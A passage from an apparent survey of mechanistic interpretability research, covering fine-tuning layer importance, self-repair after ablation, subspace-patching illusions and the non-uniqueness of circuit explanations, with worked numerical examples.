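Calculating the quotient at D was also of little use during training, because the prompts presented the three inputs in all six orders, and the position of D could attend to both N and B in only two of them.

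The experiment rules out one route for the quotient, but it does not rule out the formula. The models may still calculate a quotient at the output positions, where Darade and Thorat did not trace the computation.

### Large changes in less important layers

Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changes some layers much more than others. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that change most are also the ones the task depends on. They fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation.

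They estimated the importance of each connection between two components in the fine-tuned model as

importance = |average of g · Δa|

Δa is how much the receiving component's input changes when the sending component processes a corrupted prompt. The gradient g measures how sensitive the answer's score is to that input. Their product approximates the result of activation patching without a separate run for every connection.

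Importance was concentrated in a few layers. Attention changed across more layers, and the largest changes were often outside those few. The representation vectors changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell to about 0.7–0.9.

The importance scores seem to identify connections that the models need. Patching the top 400 with corrupted values lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections. The evidence for the mismatch is less precise, because Li and colleagues call the correlation between change and importance weak but give no coefficient.

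A component can also be essential to a task without changing during fine-tuning, if the original model already had the ability it provides. To learn which changes mattered, researchers could restore the original weights one layer at a time and measure how much performance drops.

Li and colleagues came closer to this in another experiment, where they froze the components that two tasks shared while fine-tuning on one of them. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved performance on the other task in all nine cases, by 2–84%. Changes to important components therefore probably matter even when other layers change more. But freezing any components preserves more of the original model, which could explain part of the improvement.

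### When later layers compensate

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit showed that ablation can understate a component's role because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes through the unembedding. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt.

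In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, because later components compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. An ablation can also disrupt later layers, which would make the total effect larger.

For example, suppose an attention layer contributes 2 to the logit. If that layer is removed, a later attention layer contributes 0.8 more than before, and an MLP layer subtracts 0.4 instead of 1. These changes compensate for 1.4 of the lost 2, so the logit falls by only 0.6. In the model's middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the loss.

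Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might cause backup heads. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they ablated individual heads on general text. The repair was incomplete on average, and its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

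Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost contribution.

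A component's removal can also have no effect because a later component normally erases what it writes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model, shown here for a component that writes 3:

| Later component | Output, intact | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the contribution | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Repairs its loss | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

The ablation changes nothing in either case, but the component contributes to the intact model's output only in the second.

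Partial erasure seems to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The exceptions were GPT-2 and the Phi models.

In Llama 3.1 8B, layers tended to completely cancel some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output and to reinforce others. A probe can therefore find information in one layer that the next layer removes.

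Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's output before passing it to the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added something similar to what was missing, especially early in the model. They caution that this replacement may be a separate form of self-repair.

### Patching along an unused path

Patching can make the opposite mistake and find an effect where the model normally has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only the part of a vector along one direction v, where v has length 1:

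patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h comes from the current run and h′ from another run. In their simplest example, a network takes a number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate varies with x but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5:

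| Direction patched | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly without changing the third coordinate. It measures how the runs differ in the first coordinate and writes part of that difference into the second, which never varies in normal runs.

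Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained two directions to transfer the signal for which name came first. One was in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which lies between the inhibition heads and the name-movers but had no important role in the known circuit. The other was in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect later computation. For the residual stream, they defined that part using the name-movers' query matrices.

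| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the correct one on average. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. The same phenomenon could explain why model editing can succeed in layers that do not store the fact.

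In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions reflect how distributed representations work and are not illusions. They also object that removing the ignored part can reject a genuine direction. In the three-coordinate network, the third coordinate really does carry the number, but applying this test to it reduces the output from 5 to 1.8.

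Removing part of a direction leaves a vector shorter than 1, and the 1.8 depends on whether that vector is rescaled to length 1. Without rescaling, the result is 1.8 for the third coordinate and 2.6 for v, while rescaling gives 5 for both. Neither result shows that the third coordinate is the genuine path, so the objection holds for this network.

Wu and colleagues also count a direction that changes only 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components may share the signal, so nearly halving the logit difference is a large effect for one component. Both groups found that the residual stream direction works and that the MLP layer carries little of the signal. They disagree mainly about what a successful patch shows. Makelov and colleagues' caution seems justified if the goal is to explain how the model normally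 works, because a patch can change the output along a path that the model was not using.

### More than one explanation of a network

Even in the three-coordinate network, the "genuine" path depends on the choice of coordinates. The hidden vector splits into a part along v and a remainder:

(x, 0, x) = (x/2, x/2, 0) + (x/2, −x/2, x)

The output weights turn the first part into x and the remainder into 0, so it is equally correct to say that v carries the number. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the equivalent change of coordinates in a transformer would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

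Circuits have a similar problem. As Sun and Toneva (2026) explain in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that more than one algorithm can fit a circuit and more than one circuit can implement an algorithm. Finding an explanation that fits therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

Faithfulness scores do not settle the choice, because they depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, as Miller and colleagues (2024) found. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 logits, with 3 from the circuit and 1 from the other components on every prompt. If researchers replace the other components' outputs with their averages, the extra logit remains and the circuit scores 100%, because this test measures only what varies between prompts. If they set those outputs to zero, the circuit scores 75%, because it must produce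 the whole lead alone.

The choice of ablation can reverse the apparent effect of a single head. Rushing and Nanda found that in Pythia-160M, zeroing a last-layer head's output could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's own contribution to that logit was positive, because zeroing it changed the normalisation.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's vectors are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other model.

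With n comparisons starting from each model, let s be the number of times, out of 2n, that a model is at least as close to its own variant. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the algorithms are the same, neither should be consistently closer. With n = 10, a count of 11 out of 20 gives a score of 0.9, and a count of 20 gives 0.

The method was tested on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test covered six handwritten algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

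On the indirect-object task, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could affect how similar their vectors are. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high.

The method still depends on finding the right circuit, because altering a component that matters could change the algorithm. It also compares models by the geometry of their vectors. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect this geometry to equivalence, but they become less informative when very different implementations fit the same explanation.
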